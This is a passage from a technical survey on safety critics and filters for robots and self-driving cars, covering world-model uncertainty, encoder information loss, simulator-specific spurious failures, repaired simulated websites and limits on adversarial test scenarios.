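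The centre-line test cannot reveal this problem. All the training runs stayed within 0.6 metres of the line, and the car failed as soon as it went beyond that. The data therefore ended almost where the hazard began, so a critic that learned only where the data ended would still score well at detecting the hazard.

An uncertainty penalty can punish safe situations that the training data don't cover. Seo and colleagues describe a workaround for this in their appendix. In the toy car task, a car that avoids the central obstacle may drive out of the mapped area, which is safe but not covered by the data. To keep the critic from penalising these escapes, they tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the area. They could do this because they had written the simulator, but a developer of a real robot usually cannot tell in advance which unfamiliar situations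 are harmless.

*When World Models Lie* later tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the test conditions differed from the training data, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished. The ensemble kept rating the arm's state as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy took over repeatedly until the arm stalled.

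### An adversary that has to stay plausible

UNISafe guards against a world model wrongly predicting that a failure will be avoided. Training the critic with an adversary can cause the opposite error, where the model predicts a failure that wouldn't happen. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let an adversary alter the world model's predictions directly to prepare the critic for bad luck, such as a slippery spatula. Without limits, the adversary could make the model predict failure from any state.

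The LUCID method requires the altered prediction to stay close to the model's original one and the resulting state to resemble the training data. It uses conformal prediction on held-out runs to set both thresholds.

They tested the limits on a toy car whose steering randomly reversed. With both limits in place, the critic wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe states, compared with 38.1% without the limit on unfamiliar states. When the disturbance was a continuous push instead, removing that limit raised false alarms from 2.3% to 75.9%. Halving the first limit raised the share of unsafe states the critic missed from 4.6% to 13.6%, and doubling it raised false alarms to 12.6%.

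An overly pessimistic critic did not reliably make the robot safe either. In a simulated task, an arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. With no filter, one task policy succeeded in 44% of attempts and failed in 54%. With LUCID, it succeeded in 73% and failed in 19%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the limit on unfamiliar states, it never succeeded and still failed in 43%. The adversary had learned to generate rollouts in which the block fell in physically impossible ways, and a critic that predicts failure everywhere gives the fallback policy no basis for choosing between actions.

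They also reversed the adversary's objective, so that it altered predictions to help the car. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the altered predictions showed the car escaping when a crash was certain, and the critic missed 32% of the unsafe states, compared with 6% with the limit.

LUCID checks only whether the imagined state looks familiar, a kind of check that worked poorly for Seo and colleagues. It probably works better here because the adversary changes the imagined state itself and can make it look unfamiliar. But in the case of the jumping car, the model's own prediction is wrong but looks ordinary, so it would probably pass both of LUCID's limits.

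On a real arm that had to slide a fried egg onto a plate, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

### Confident errors

An ensemble misses errors that its members share, as the Wall task in the previous section showed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, and that their ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect the model's true uncertainty.

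In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested how well disagreement tracks error over longer imagined runs. They used the same type of world model as UNISafe on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. For each 50-step imagined run, they executed the same actions in the real simulator and compared the body positions.

When a run started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the position error kept growing. The model's predictions seemed to move back towards familiar states, much as they did with the car in the rectangle. Disagreement stayed low throughout runs that started in a familiar state, even though the error grew in those too. The imagined runs also earned more reward than the real ones.

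The first pattern may be less harmful for UNISafe than it looks. UNISafe's update rule takes the minimum over time, so a single step above the threshold counts as a failure even if later steps look familiar. The second pattern is more serious because if the error builds up gradually and no step exceeds the threshold, the critic will treat the whole run as reliable. Berger and colleagues did not train any safety critics, so they did not measure how often this leads to a missed hazard.

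*When World Models Lie* describes a case in which ensemble disagreement failed to reveal a hazard. A toy car enters a slippery patch that makes it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. None of the 1,500 training runs included the patch. The networks in the ensemble had all learned the same normal speed, so they were all wrong inside the patch but disagreed no more than they did outside it. UNISafe did not intervene in time, and the car hit an obstacle.

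### Correcting the critic with observed errors

The remedy in *When World Models Lie* is to measure the world model's prediction error at every step. The model predicts the next latent state, the encoder then computes the actual one from the new camera image, and the distance between the two is the observed error.

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around its next predicted latent state. It decides whether to intervene based on the lowest V of any latent state within that radius. When recent predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost normally. Larger errors widen the radius, so the search includes worse outcomes.

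*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the radius during operation. The target is for errors to exceed the radius in a fixed share of steps, 20% in the arm experiments. The filter keeps a working rate, which also starts at 20%, and sets the radius so that this share of past errors would exceed it. When a new error exceeds the radius, the working rate falls by 4 percentage points, which enlarges the radius. Otherwise, the rate rises by 1 point. If five errors in a row exceed the radius, the rate therefore falls from 20% to zero and the radius reaches its upper limit. Held-out runs determine that limit, which is meant to keep the search out of meaningless states.

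In the slippery patch, the observed error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. A hardware test then compared four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Its 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures under three conditions.

- Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the recorded failures.
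- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few.
- When the camera images arrived ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

Late images are difficult for UNISafe because each one looks normal. The new filter detects that they don't match its predictions.

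This approach has a different weakness because it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. The slippery patch gave some warning because the car sped up before it reached the obstacle. A Jenga tower that collapses at the first bad push might give none. The filter also relies on the original critic. If the critic has learned to rate an entire region as safe, as with the jumping car, the search may find no low value nearby, however large the error. The calculation takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 17 or 18, which was still fast enough for the robot.

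### When the encoder leaves out the hazard

The encoder can also lose information about the hazard before the model predicts the next state. If it discards the height of the delivery robot's load, a robot with a high load and one with a low load will have the same latent state at the kerb. Any filter that receives only this state has to stop both robots or neither.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much unnecessary caution this causes. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step.

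Suppose 400 of 1,000 safe steps share a cell with an unsafe step, so the overlap is 0.4. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject every unsafe step only by rejecting every cell that contains one, so it must also reject at least those 400 safe steps. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the minimum fraction of safe steps such a filter must reject in order to reject every unsafe one.

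One experiment compared safety filters with three different encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a random place and is visible only on camera. The first filter used the world model's own latent state, the second used a world model that had also learned to predict the safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. All three used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe actions they accepted to about 2%.

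| Measurement | World model's encoder | Encoder trained jointly on safety | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Mootz and colleagues tested what each encoder kept by making 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the world model's encoder distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter on the separate safety encoder did so in 86%. The block was visible in the images, but the world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and it could do that well enough without encoding the block.

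A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this failure. The filter on the world model's encoder met its overall target, accepting only 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but it accepted 15.3% of those made unsafe by the block. The overall rate stayed low because most hazards came from the walls, and the filter refused many actions near them, where the ball's position and speed were enough to reveal the danger.

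With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended against the block fell from 11% to 1%. Collisions with walls ended 6% of runs, compared with 37% with no filter and 1% or less with each of the other two filters.

The overlap is a way to compare encoders, but it does not predict how many safe actions a deployed filter will refuse. The classifiers in the table's filters can make different decisions within a cell, so the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on how finely the cells divide the data. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 0.37 for the separate encoder. When Mootz and colleagues let the filters accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three refused about 4% of safe ones.

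These filters learned from recorded steps in a single maze, but a critic trained on imagined runs gets its states from the same kind of encoder. If the encoder leaves out the block, every imagined future starts from a latent state that does not contain it, so a better transition model, an ensemble or a plausibility constraint cannot restore it.

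## Failures that belong to the simulator

A hand-written simulator stores the position of every object, so it cannot lose an obstacle the way a learned encoder can. Its errors come from the rules engineers wrote for motion, contact and sensing. These rules are approximations, so some of the falls and collisions they produce would not happen in the real world.

### How a simulator creates failures of its own

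Simulators advance in small time steps, and simple ones check for contact only once per step. Suppose the delivery robot drives into a kerb at 1.5 metres per second. With a step of 0.1 seconds, its wheel can be 15 centimetres inside the kerb before the simulator detects the contact. One common method then pushes the overlapping objects apart as if a compressed spring lay between them. A step of 0.01 seconds would limit the overlap to 1.5 centimetres. Because the energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, the 15 centimetre overlap releases 100 times as much energy. The simulated robot flips over, while the real one would have bumped the kerb and stopped.

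Other errors have nothing to do with physics. A simulated distance sensor may miss a pedestrian the real sensor would detect. If the control software and the simulator run as separate programs, messages between them can arrive late, and the simulated robot brakes too late because of a delay that the real robot doesn't have. Simulators also contain ordinary programming mistakes.

Optimizers have exploited such errors for decades. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved swimming and walking creatures made of blocks. He warned that evolution would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, or even rounding errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it and "surf" it to the hiders'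 shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the floor.

A search for failures oversamples the same simulator errors. Suppose 10,000 random simulated runs contain 100 genuine falls and 10 caused by the kerb error, so about 9% of the falls are spurious. If the spurious falls are the most violent, a search that keeps the ten most violent runs and varies them will keep only spurious ones. Most of the falls it then finds may come from the same error.

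### The same tests in two driving simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues made an early measurement of the problem in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020). They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The software under test was the same in both, and the scene was only a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right.

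A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, searched for scenarios in which the car and the pedestrian came close together in distance and time. It set the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The team ran the search 40 times in each simulator and obtained 400 scenarios from each. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. There were 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

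Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Result in the other simulator | 229 unsafe scenarios from PreScan | 236 unsafe scenarios from Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsafe | 78 (34.1%) | 212 (89.8%) |
| Still a hit or near miss, but the system detected the pedestrian | 45 (19.7%) | 0 |
| No longer a hit or near miss | 106 (46.3%) | 24 (10.2%) |

Most of the lost failures disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough. Small differences in movement can cause this, since a car at 70 kilometres per hour travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second and the limit for a near miss was one metre or half a second. The other 45 disappeared because the system detected a pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC that it had missed in PreScan. The simulated sensors or the pedestrian's movement could explain that difference.

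The asymmetry suggests that the Pro-SiVIC search mostly found scenarios that are unsafe in both simulators, while the PreScan search also found many that are unsafe only in PreScan. Pro-SiVIC also had failures of its own, in 38 of the 171 PreScan scenarios where the system had detected the pedestrian. Among scenarios chosen by the PreScan search, a PreScan failure therefore raised the chance of a Pro-SiVIC failure only from 22% to 34%. Borg and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Pro-SiVIC is not necessarily the more accurate simulator, because a simulator can also produce fewer failures by making scenarios too easy.

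Timing also differed. Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds, but the warning system's program was too slow and lost about one in five. At the highest speed tested, the car travels a metre between messages, so one lost message could hide a near miss. The team ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, kept the most frequent result and concluded that the lost messages had not affected that result.

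They also fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each simulator's results to predict which scenarios were unsafe. The PreScan tree relied mainly on the car's speed, and 181 of the 229 failures involved a car travelling faster than 68 kilometres per hour. In the Pro-SiVIC tree, most failures involved a pedestrian walking faster than 1.17 metres per second at an angle of at least 100.5°. The only pattern common to both simulators was that every scenario with a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour or more was unsafe.

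These trees are very simple predictors of danger, and each had learned its own simulator. In one possible scenario, a car drives at 50 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second, at an angle of 110°. The PreScan tree puts this scenario in a group with almost no failures, while the Pro-SiVIC tree puts it in the group with most of the failures. Held-out scenarios from a single simulator would not reveal this disagreement. But some of the difference comes from the searches, because each tree was built only from scenarios its own search had chosen. The PreScan search, for instance, kept none in which the car drove slower than 36 kilometres per hour.

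Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing search goals that depend little on a simulator's internal parts. When they re-ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, one of their own goals, the pedestrian's smallest distance from the warning zone, changed by at most a metre in 87% of cases. Another, the shortest time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%.

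### Requiring simulators to agree

If most simulator errors are specific to one simulator, developers can remove many spurious failures by keeping only those that also occur in a second one. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call this approach *digital siblings*. They tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. They searched for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then drove every road in the other. For each type of road, defined by its sharpest curve and number of bends, they multiplied the two failure rates. If the car always stays in its lane in one simulator, the product is zero, even if the car leaves its lane in the other.

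A third simulator, built to copy a particular small-scale car, served as the benchmark. In four of six comparisons, the two sibling simulators' combined prediction identified its failures better than either sibling did alone. In the other two, one sibling alone did better.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates can understate the risk. If a type of road causes failure 50% of the time in each simulator, the product is only 25%. A critic trained on these products would underestimate the danger most where the outcome is uncertain.

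Separate searches also spend much of their time on failures that the second simulator will reject. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore search in two simulators at once with a method called MultiSim. A genetic algorithm proposes a road, the car drives it in both simulators, and the road receives four scores:

- how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in the first simulator
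- how far it strays in the second
- how much these two distances differ
- how different the road is from those already found

The search favours roads where the car strays far in both simulators and by similar amounts. A road counts as a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both.

Sorokin and colleagues used three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and three lane-keeping networks. They tested a sample of the failing roads five times each in every simulator the search had not used, and counted a failure as *valid* if the car left its lane every time. On average, 47% of the failures from a single simulator were valid, compared with 65% when they merged two separate searches and 70% with the joint search.

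The comparison with a single simulator overstates the benefit of the joint search. Failures from one simulator still had to recur in two others, while those from the joint search had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. Merged searches had the same final test as the joint search, and compared with them, searching jointly added about 5 points. In some settings it also found many more valid failures in the same time.

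Results varied widely around the averages. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network but only 26% for another. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for that second network. The team suggests that some pairs expose faults in controlling the car and others faults in interpreting images. A developer therefore cannot assume that a pair of simulators that worked for one network will work for the next.

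Some disagreements between the simulators had a recognisable cause. In BeamNG, one network sometimes drove into the left lane when a stretch of road shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn, but in Donkey it stayed in its lane. Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, so a critic trained only on Udacity failures could learn to treat sharp bends as dangerous for every car.

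### The failures that agreement keeps and discards

"Valid" in this study means that the simulators agree, and nobody tested the roads with a real car. As with an ensemble of networks, agreement is weaker evidence when the simulators share errors.

Suppose the delivery company tests 10,000 scenarios, of which 100 would really tip the robot. Each simulator reproduces 80% of the real falls and also shows a fall in 5% of the safe scenarios. One simulator alone gives 80 real falls and 495 spurious ones, so 14% of the falls are real. If the two simulators err independently, requiring them to agree leaves 64 real falls and about 25 spurious ones, so 72% are real. If instead half of each simulator's spurious falls have a shared cause, such as treating the tyres as perfectly rigid, about 254 spurious falls remain and only 20% of the falls are real.

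Simulators often share software and physics assumptions. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat objects as rigid, while BeamNG models them as deformable. Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures with BeamNG and Donkey, then checked them in Udacity. Because Udacity and Donkey are so similar, the 99% result is weaker evidence than the same result from an unrelated simulator would have been.

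Requiring simulators to agree also discards real dangers. In the example, it removes 16 of the 80 real falls that a single simulator would have found. If only one simulator models soft tyres, this requirement removes every fall that depends on them, leaving a coverage gap in the critic.

Discarding scenarios on which simulators disagree is especially likely to remove borderline cases. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict such disagreements from a road's shape and used it to skip those roads during the search. This raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44% for the network that had done worst. The predicted disagreements tended to lie between the types of road on which the car failed and those on which it succeeded. A tester looking for clear faults can skip these roads, but a critic has to learn where safe driving ends, and without them it would learn mostly from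 extreme cases. Developers could leave disputed scenarios unlabelled or give them an intermediate risk. Labelling them safe would teach the critic to miss any that are real hazards.

### Checking simulated failures on a real car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a real one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulator built to copy it. They matched the track, camera and steering, then drove three lane-keeping networks through 321 test laps in each setting. They degraded the camera images in 285 of these laps, for example with blur, fog or noise. They added an adversarial pattern, an image optimized to make the network steer the wrong way, in the other 36.

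With the adversarial patterns, the networks failed in 32 of 36 laps in simulation but in only 22 of 36 on the real track. One network failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean simulated images are easier to attack because their pixel values are more predictable.

The degraded images had the opposite effect. Total failures were similar, at 197 in simulation and 206 in reality, but the car left the track for good in 152 simulated laps and 191 real ones. Simulation exaggerated the danger from optimized disturbances and underestimated the damage from ordinary ones, so a critic trained on the simulated laps could make both errors.

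The team trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, so some of the gap between the two settings may come from the separate training instead of from the simulator.

The simulator in this study is the same kind of copy that Biagiola and colleagues used as their standard. Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference between the steering commands in the simulator and in reality, but the car's position on the track differed between the two for all three networks. So matching steering commands are not enough to show that a simulated car will leave the road where the real one would.

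Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to select test cases, then ran them with a real, full-size autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site. They report in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that simulation can be effective at choosing which cases to run on the track.

### From a cheap simulator to a better one

Developers often have a fast, crude simulator and a slow, detailed one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) use the fast one to find candidate failures and the slow one to check and adapt them. Their adversary searches for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a collision.

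Once the adversary has caused a collision in the crude simulator, the method replays the same disturbances in the detailed one. This may not produce a collision, because the two simulators differ. The method therefore works backward from the end of the replay:

1. It starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end and trains the adversary to cause a collision from there.
2. When the adversary succeeds, the method moves the starting point four steps earlier and continues the training.
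3. If the adversary doesn't succeed within a set number of attempts, the method moves the starting point back anyway.
4. After five such moves in a row without a collision, it rejects the candidate as spurious.

Working backward makes the problem easier because the adversary has already learned to finish from the later starting point and has to learn only a few new steps. It should also rule out many spurious candidates early, using short simulations that take little compute.

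Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 40 kilometres per hour. Each row below shows one way the crude simulator differed from the detailed one.

| Crude simulator | Crude steps | Detailed steps, working backward | Detailed steps, searching directly | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 | 44.1% |
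| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 | 28.5% |
| No filter for tracking the pedestrian | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 | 41.5% |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 | 4.7% |

Starting from the adversary trained in the crude simulator reduced the share to 34% in the first case and about 6% in the next two. In other trials, however, this shortcut found no collision.

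The savings are measured only in steps of the detailed simulator. In the first three cases, the crude and detailed steps together exceed those of the direct search, so the method saves time only if crude steps run much faster, as they often do. In a further test with DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 265,450 steps it first ran in the crude simulator would have taken about 27 days.

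Koren and colleagues do not report how many candidates the method rejected or how many of those rejections were correct, so the filter remains largely untested. An accepted candidate also does not prove that the original failure was realistic. If the crude simulator throws the delivery robot over a kerb, the adversary may find that a strong push at the same place tips it over in the detailed one. The developers should then train the critic on the push and discard the original fall.

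The method can also miss failures, because it searches only near those that the crude simulator can produce. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one. They consider this acceptable for finding an instructive failure but not for estimating the total risk, which is closer to what a critic has to do. If the detailed simulator has errors, the backward search can also end on a failure caused by one of them.

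### Websites that no agent could use

Web agents, which are programs that use websites, can also fail because of faults in the simulated sites they practice on. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 such sites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. The sites looked plausible but averaged 12.4 defects each. An automatic search found a working series of actions for only 48.6% of the tasks, and on most of the others the agent would fail whatever it did.

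One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The shop listed the mouse at $24.99, but the product page showed $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button recorded an order. A critic trained on these failures could learn that clicking "Add to cart" leads to failure.

The remedy is to check and repair each site before training. Fixed rules check for broken links and invalid data, and language models check for implausible content, contradictions between pages and missing steps. The system repairs the defects in order of importance, starting with those that cause others, then rechecks the affected pages. It accepts a task once it finds a series of actions that completes the task.

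| Measure | Before repair | Fixed rules only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per site | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Tasks with a working solution | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Tasks that people completed | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |

The repair process uses the same search that produces the second row, so it could have learned to satisfy the search without fixing the sites. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample with a separately written search, which found solutions for 92.9% of the repaired tasks. When they replayed tasks by hand, 91.7% worked.

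On the unrepaired sites, broken tasks and faulty updates to the site's data caused most of the agent's failures. After repair, most of the remaining failures were the agent's own mistakes, such as clicking the wrong element or skipping a step. The repairs also helped on WebShop, a separate shopping benchmark, where success rose from 29.6% for an agent trained on unrepaired sites to 37.2% for one trained on repaired sites. Adding rewards for intermediate progress raised it to 43.8%.

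When Zhang and colleagues put individual defects back into repaired sites, missing buttons and impossible tasks reduced the agent's success most, although content errors were more common. A developer with little time should therefore first check whether each task can be completed.

This check finds sites where a task can't be completed, but it can miss sites that count mistakes as successes. If a simulated bank accepts a transfer to a mistyped account number and marks the task complete, the task still passes the check because it has a working solution. A critic trained on that site would learn that the mistake is harmless.

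## Disturbances that could not happen and accidents that no one could avoid

Even a perfect simulator can produce spurious failures if an adversary gives it a disturbance that could not happen in reality. If a sideways force of 500 newtons hits the delivery robot out of empty air, the simulator will correctly show the robot falling over, but nothing on a real street produces that force.

### How implausible disturbances mislead a critic

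Generated failures can include impossible inputs, such as a push with no source or a tilt reading that jumps from 2° to 40° in a hundredth of a second, far faster than the robot can fall. If such jumps occur only in the generated falls, the critic can learn to rely on them and miss a real fall, in which the reading climbs over about half a second. A push with no source causes a different error if the critic uses camera images. Nobody appears in the images before the push, so the critic cannot learn to watch for people and may learn that empty streets are dangerous.

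Some failures depend on a combination of individually possible inputs that could not occur together. An adversary that chooses the weight and height of the robot's load separately can put 30 kg at the top of an otherwise empty compartment, with nothing holding it up. The robot then tips on almost any kerb. If the critic's inputs include the load's weight but not its height, it will raise its risk estimate for every heavy load.

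Seo and Bajcsy describe a similar case with their toy car whose steering randomly reverses. Reversals don't affect the car when it drives straight, because zero steering stays zero when its sign flips. But an unrestricted adversary can make the world model show the car turning into the obstacle even when its steering is straight. The critic then rates a safe action as dangerous. This may help explain why false alarms rose so sharply when they removed the limit on unfamiliar states.

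A disturbance can also be possible but leave the delivery robot no way to avoid an accident. Suppose one van in 1,000 swerves into the robot while overtaking it, too late for the robot to brake or steer away. With γ at 0.9, the risk one step before the swerve is 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.1%. An adversary that controls the van swerves every time, so a critic trained against it learns a risk of 90%. The critic then rates a crash as very likely whenever a van is alongside, although the real robot is almost always unharmed.

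*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) argues that such scenarios also make driving policies too cautious, because the policy receives the same large penalty whatever it does.

### Limits on forces, readings and movements

The simplest constraint is a cap on the size of the disturbance. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) adds disturbances to an expert's commands to a four-legged robot to represent the mistakes that a policy imitating the expert might make. It derives its cap from this known source of error and limits the disturbances to 70% of the robot's control range. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a safety critic against an adversary that plays the opposing robot in a game, which ties the disturbance to what an opponent could do.

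Where a force acts matters as much as its size. A 30 kg robot with wheels 50 cm apart starts to tip when a sideways push produces a torque of about 74 newton-metres. A push of 100 newtons produces 100 newton-metres at a height of 1 metre, but only 30 at 30 cm. If an adversary can set the height, it will apply the force as high as it can, perhaps above the robot's lid. Developers can prevent this by allowing forces only on surfaces that a person or object could touch.

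A cap on the rate of change rules out sudden jumps in sensor readings. If the robot's tilt can change by at most 200° per second and the sensor reports 100 times a second, two successive readings can differ by at most 2°.

Separate caps still allow impossible combinations, such as the heavy load with nothing under it. For vehicles, a motion model removes many of these combinations by calculating some quantities from others. The adversary does not choose a car's position directly. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, let it choose only an acceleration, a, and a turning rate, ω. The speed, v, and heading, θ, then follow from

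v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ω(t) · Δt

where Δt is the length of a time step. The average speed and heading over the step determine the new position. For pedestrians, Zeng and colleagues limit acceleration to 2 m/s² and speed to 3.5 m/s. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from the car's path therefore needs about 1.7 seconds to reach it, whereas an adversary that could set positions directly could put the pedestrian there in one step.

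The limits must also be physically possible in combination. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows turning rates of up to 1.5 radians per second. At 10 m/s, turning that fast needs a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. Zeng and colleagues therefore also limit sideways acceleration and the sharpness of the turn. *SaFeR* instead relies on a learned model of traffic to exclude unlikely movements.

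### Requiring a way to escape

A car can obey every motion limit and still swerve so late that no one could react. Several generators therefore keep a scenario only if the tested car could have avoided the accident.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simple rule. It examines the last two seconds before a collision and counts the collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

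d = v² / (2a) + 1.5

Here v is the car's speed, a is an assumed maximum braking of 6.5 m/s², and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 50 km/h, the distance is 16.3 metres. The rule leaves out reaction time, and it can count a last-moment swerve as avoidable because the road ahead was clear until the swerve began. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as only weak evidence that the driving system has a fault that developers could correct.

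Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use a stricter definition, which asks whether any way of driving would have kept the car safe:

V(s) = min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>t</sub> h(s<sub>t</sub>)

The function h is −1 while the car keeps a set distance from every other vehicle and positive when it comes closer. V(s) is the worst value of h the car will reach from state s under the safest possible policy, π. It is like the value in a latent safety filter, except that here high values mean danger. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy avoids the danger. The set of all such states is the *largest feasible region*.

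FREA learns V from recorded runs of several driving programs, since runs of a single program would show only the escapes that program uses. It then trains an adversary to control nearby cars. The adversary earns reward for creating conflicts while the tested car stays inside the feasible region, and for making an escape possible again if the car leaves the region or is about to.

The FREA tests took place at junctions in Carla, a driving simulator, and the same program drove the tested car each time. The infeasible ratio below measures how much of the driving fell outside the feasible region.

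| Adversary | Collision rate | Infeasible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| KING, an earlier method that steers other cars towards a collision | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with no avoidability limit | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| The same, with a fixed penalty for leaving the feasible region | 11.3% | 34.9% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% |

FREA still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic did. But the infeasible ratio fell far less than the collision rate. Either the car often came too close to another vehicle without touching it, or the learned network classified states as infeasible even though the car recovered from them.

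The second possibility matters because the network that judges avoidability is itself a safety critic and can make the same kinds of error as the critic it is meant to protect. Chen and colleagues report that the learned region changed with the training settings, mainly because they had little data. Their adversary also tended to break traffic rules.

Cui and colleagues used the same definition in SaFeR, which they compared with FREA on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. They first had the tested car follow its recorded path without reacting, then had a planning program try to avoid the collision. In SaFeR's scenarios, the non-reacting car collided 76% of the time and the planner avoided a collision 87% of the time, compared with 54% and 72% in FREA's. Without the avoidability limit, SaFeR's collision rate rose only to 83%, but the planner's success rate fell to 53%. The limit therefore removed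 many scenarios that the planner could not solve while lowering the collision rate only slightly.

A planner's failure does not prove that a collision was unavoidable, because a better planner might have avoided it. SaFeR also learned what is avoidable partly from runs in which the same planner drove the car, and this may have favoured SaFeR.

Mei and colleagues train their generator to favor scenarios that a rule-based driver survives. Unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The average shortest time to collision hardly changed, at 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios remained risky. Because the team also used this driver to test whether scenarios were solvable, some of the improvement could come from scenarios that suit its way of driving.

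### Reaction time and hindsight

An escape also has to be possible for a driver who does not know what will happen. Zeng and colleagues define when an attack becomes visible. If the car ahead brakes, this is when it has decelerated at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The tested car must keep to its original course until 0.6 seconds after that moment, when it may respond.

The program that finds the escape is still given the attacker's entire future path, so it could pick a gap that no driver would have risked. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed response in which the car braked in its lane after the delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 of their valid scenarios and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². The tests do not count collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, and 14 of the 284 scenarios passed the main test only because of this exception.

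This is strong evidence that the accidents were avoidable. But 2.0 m/s² is less than a third of the braking that *Teach-to-Crash* assumes a car can achieve, so these scenarios are far from the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.

The attacker's path and the escape also have to be computed separately. When Zeng and colleagues let the escape's safety goals change the attacker's path as well, the easiest way to meet those goals was to remove the attack, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%.

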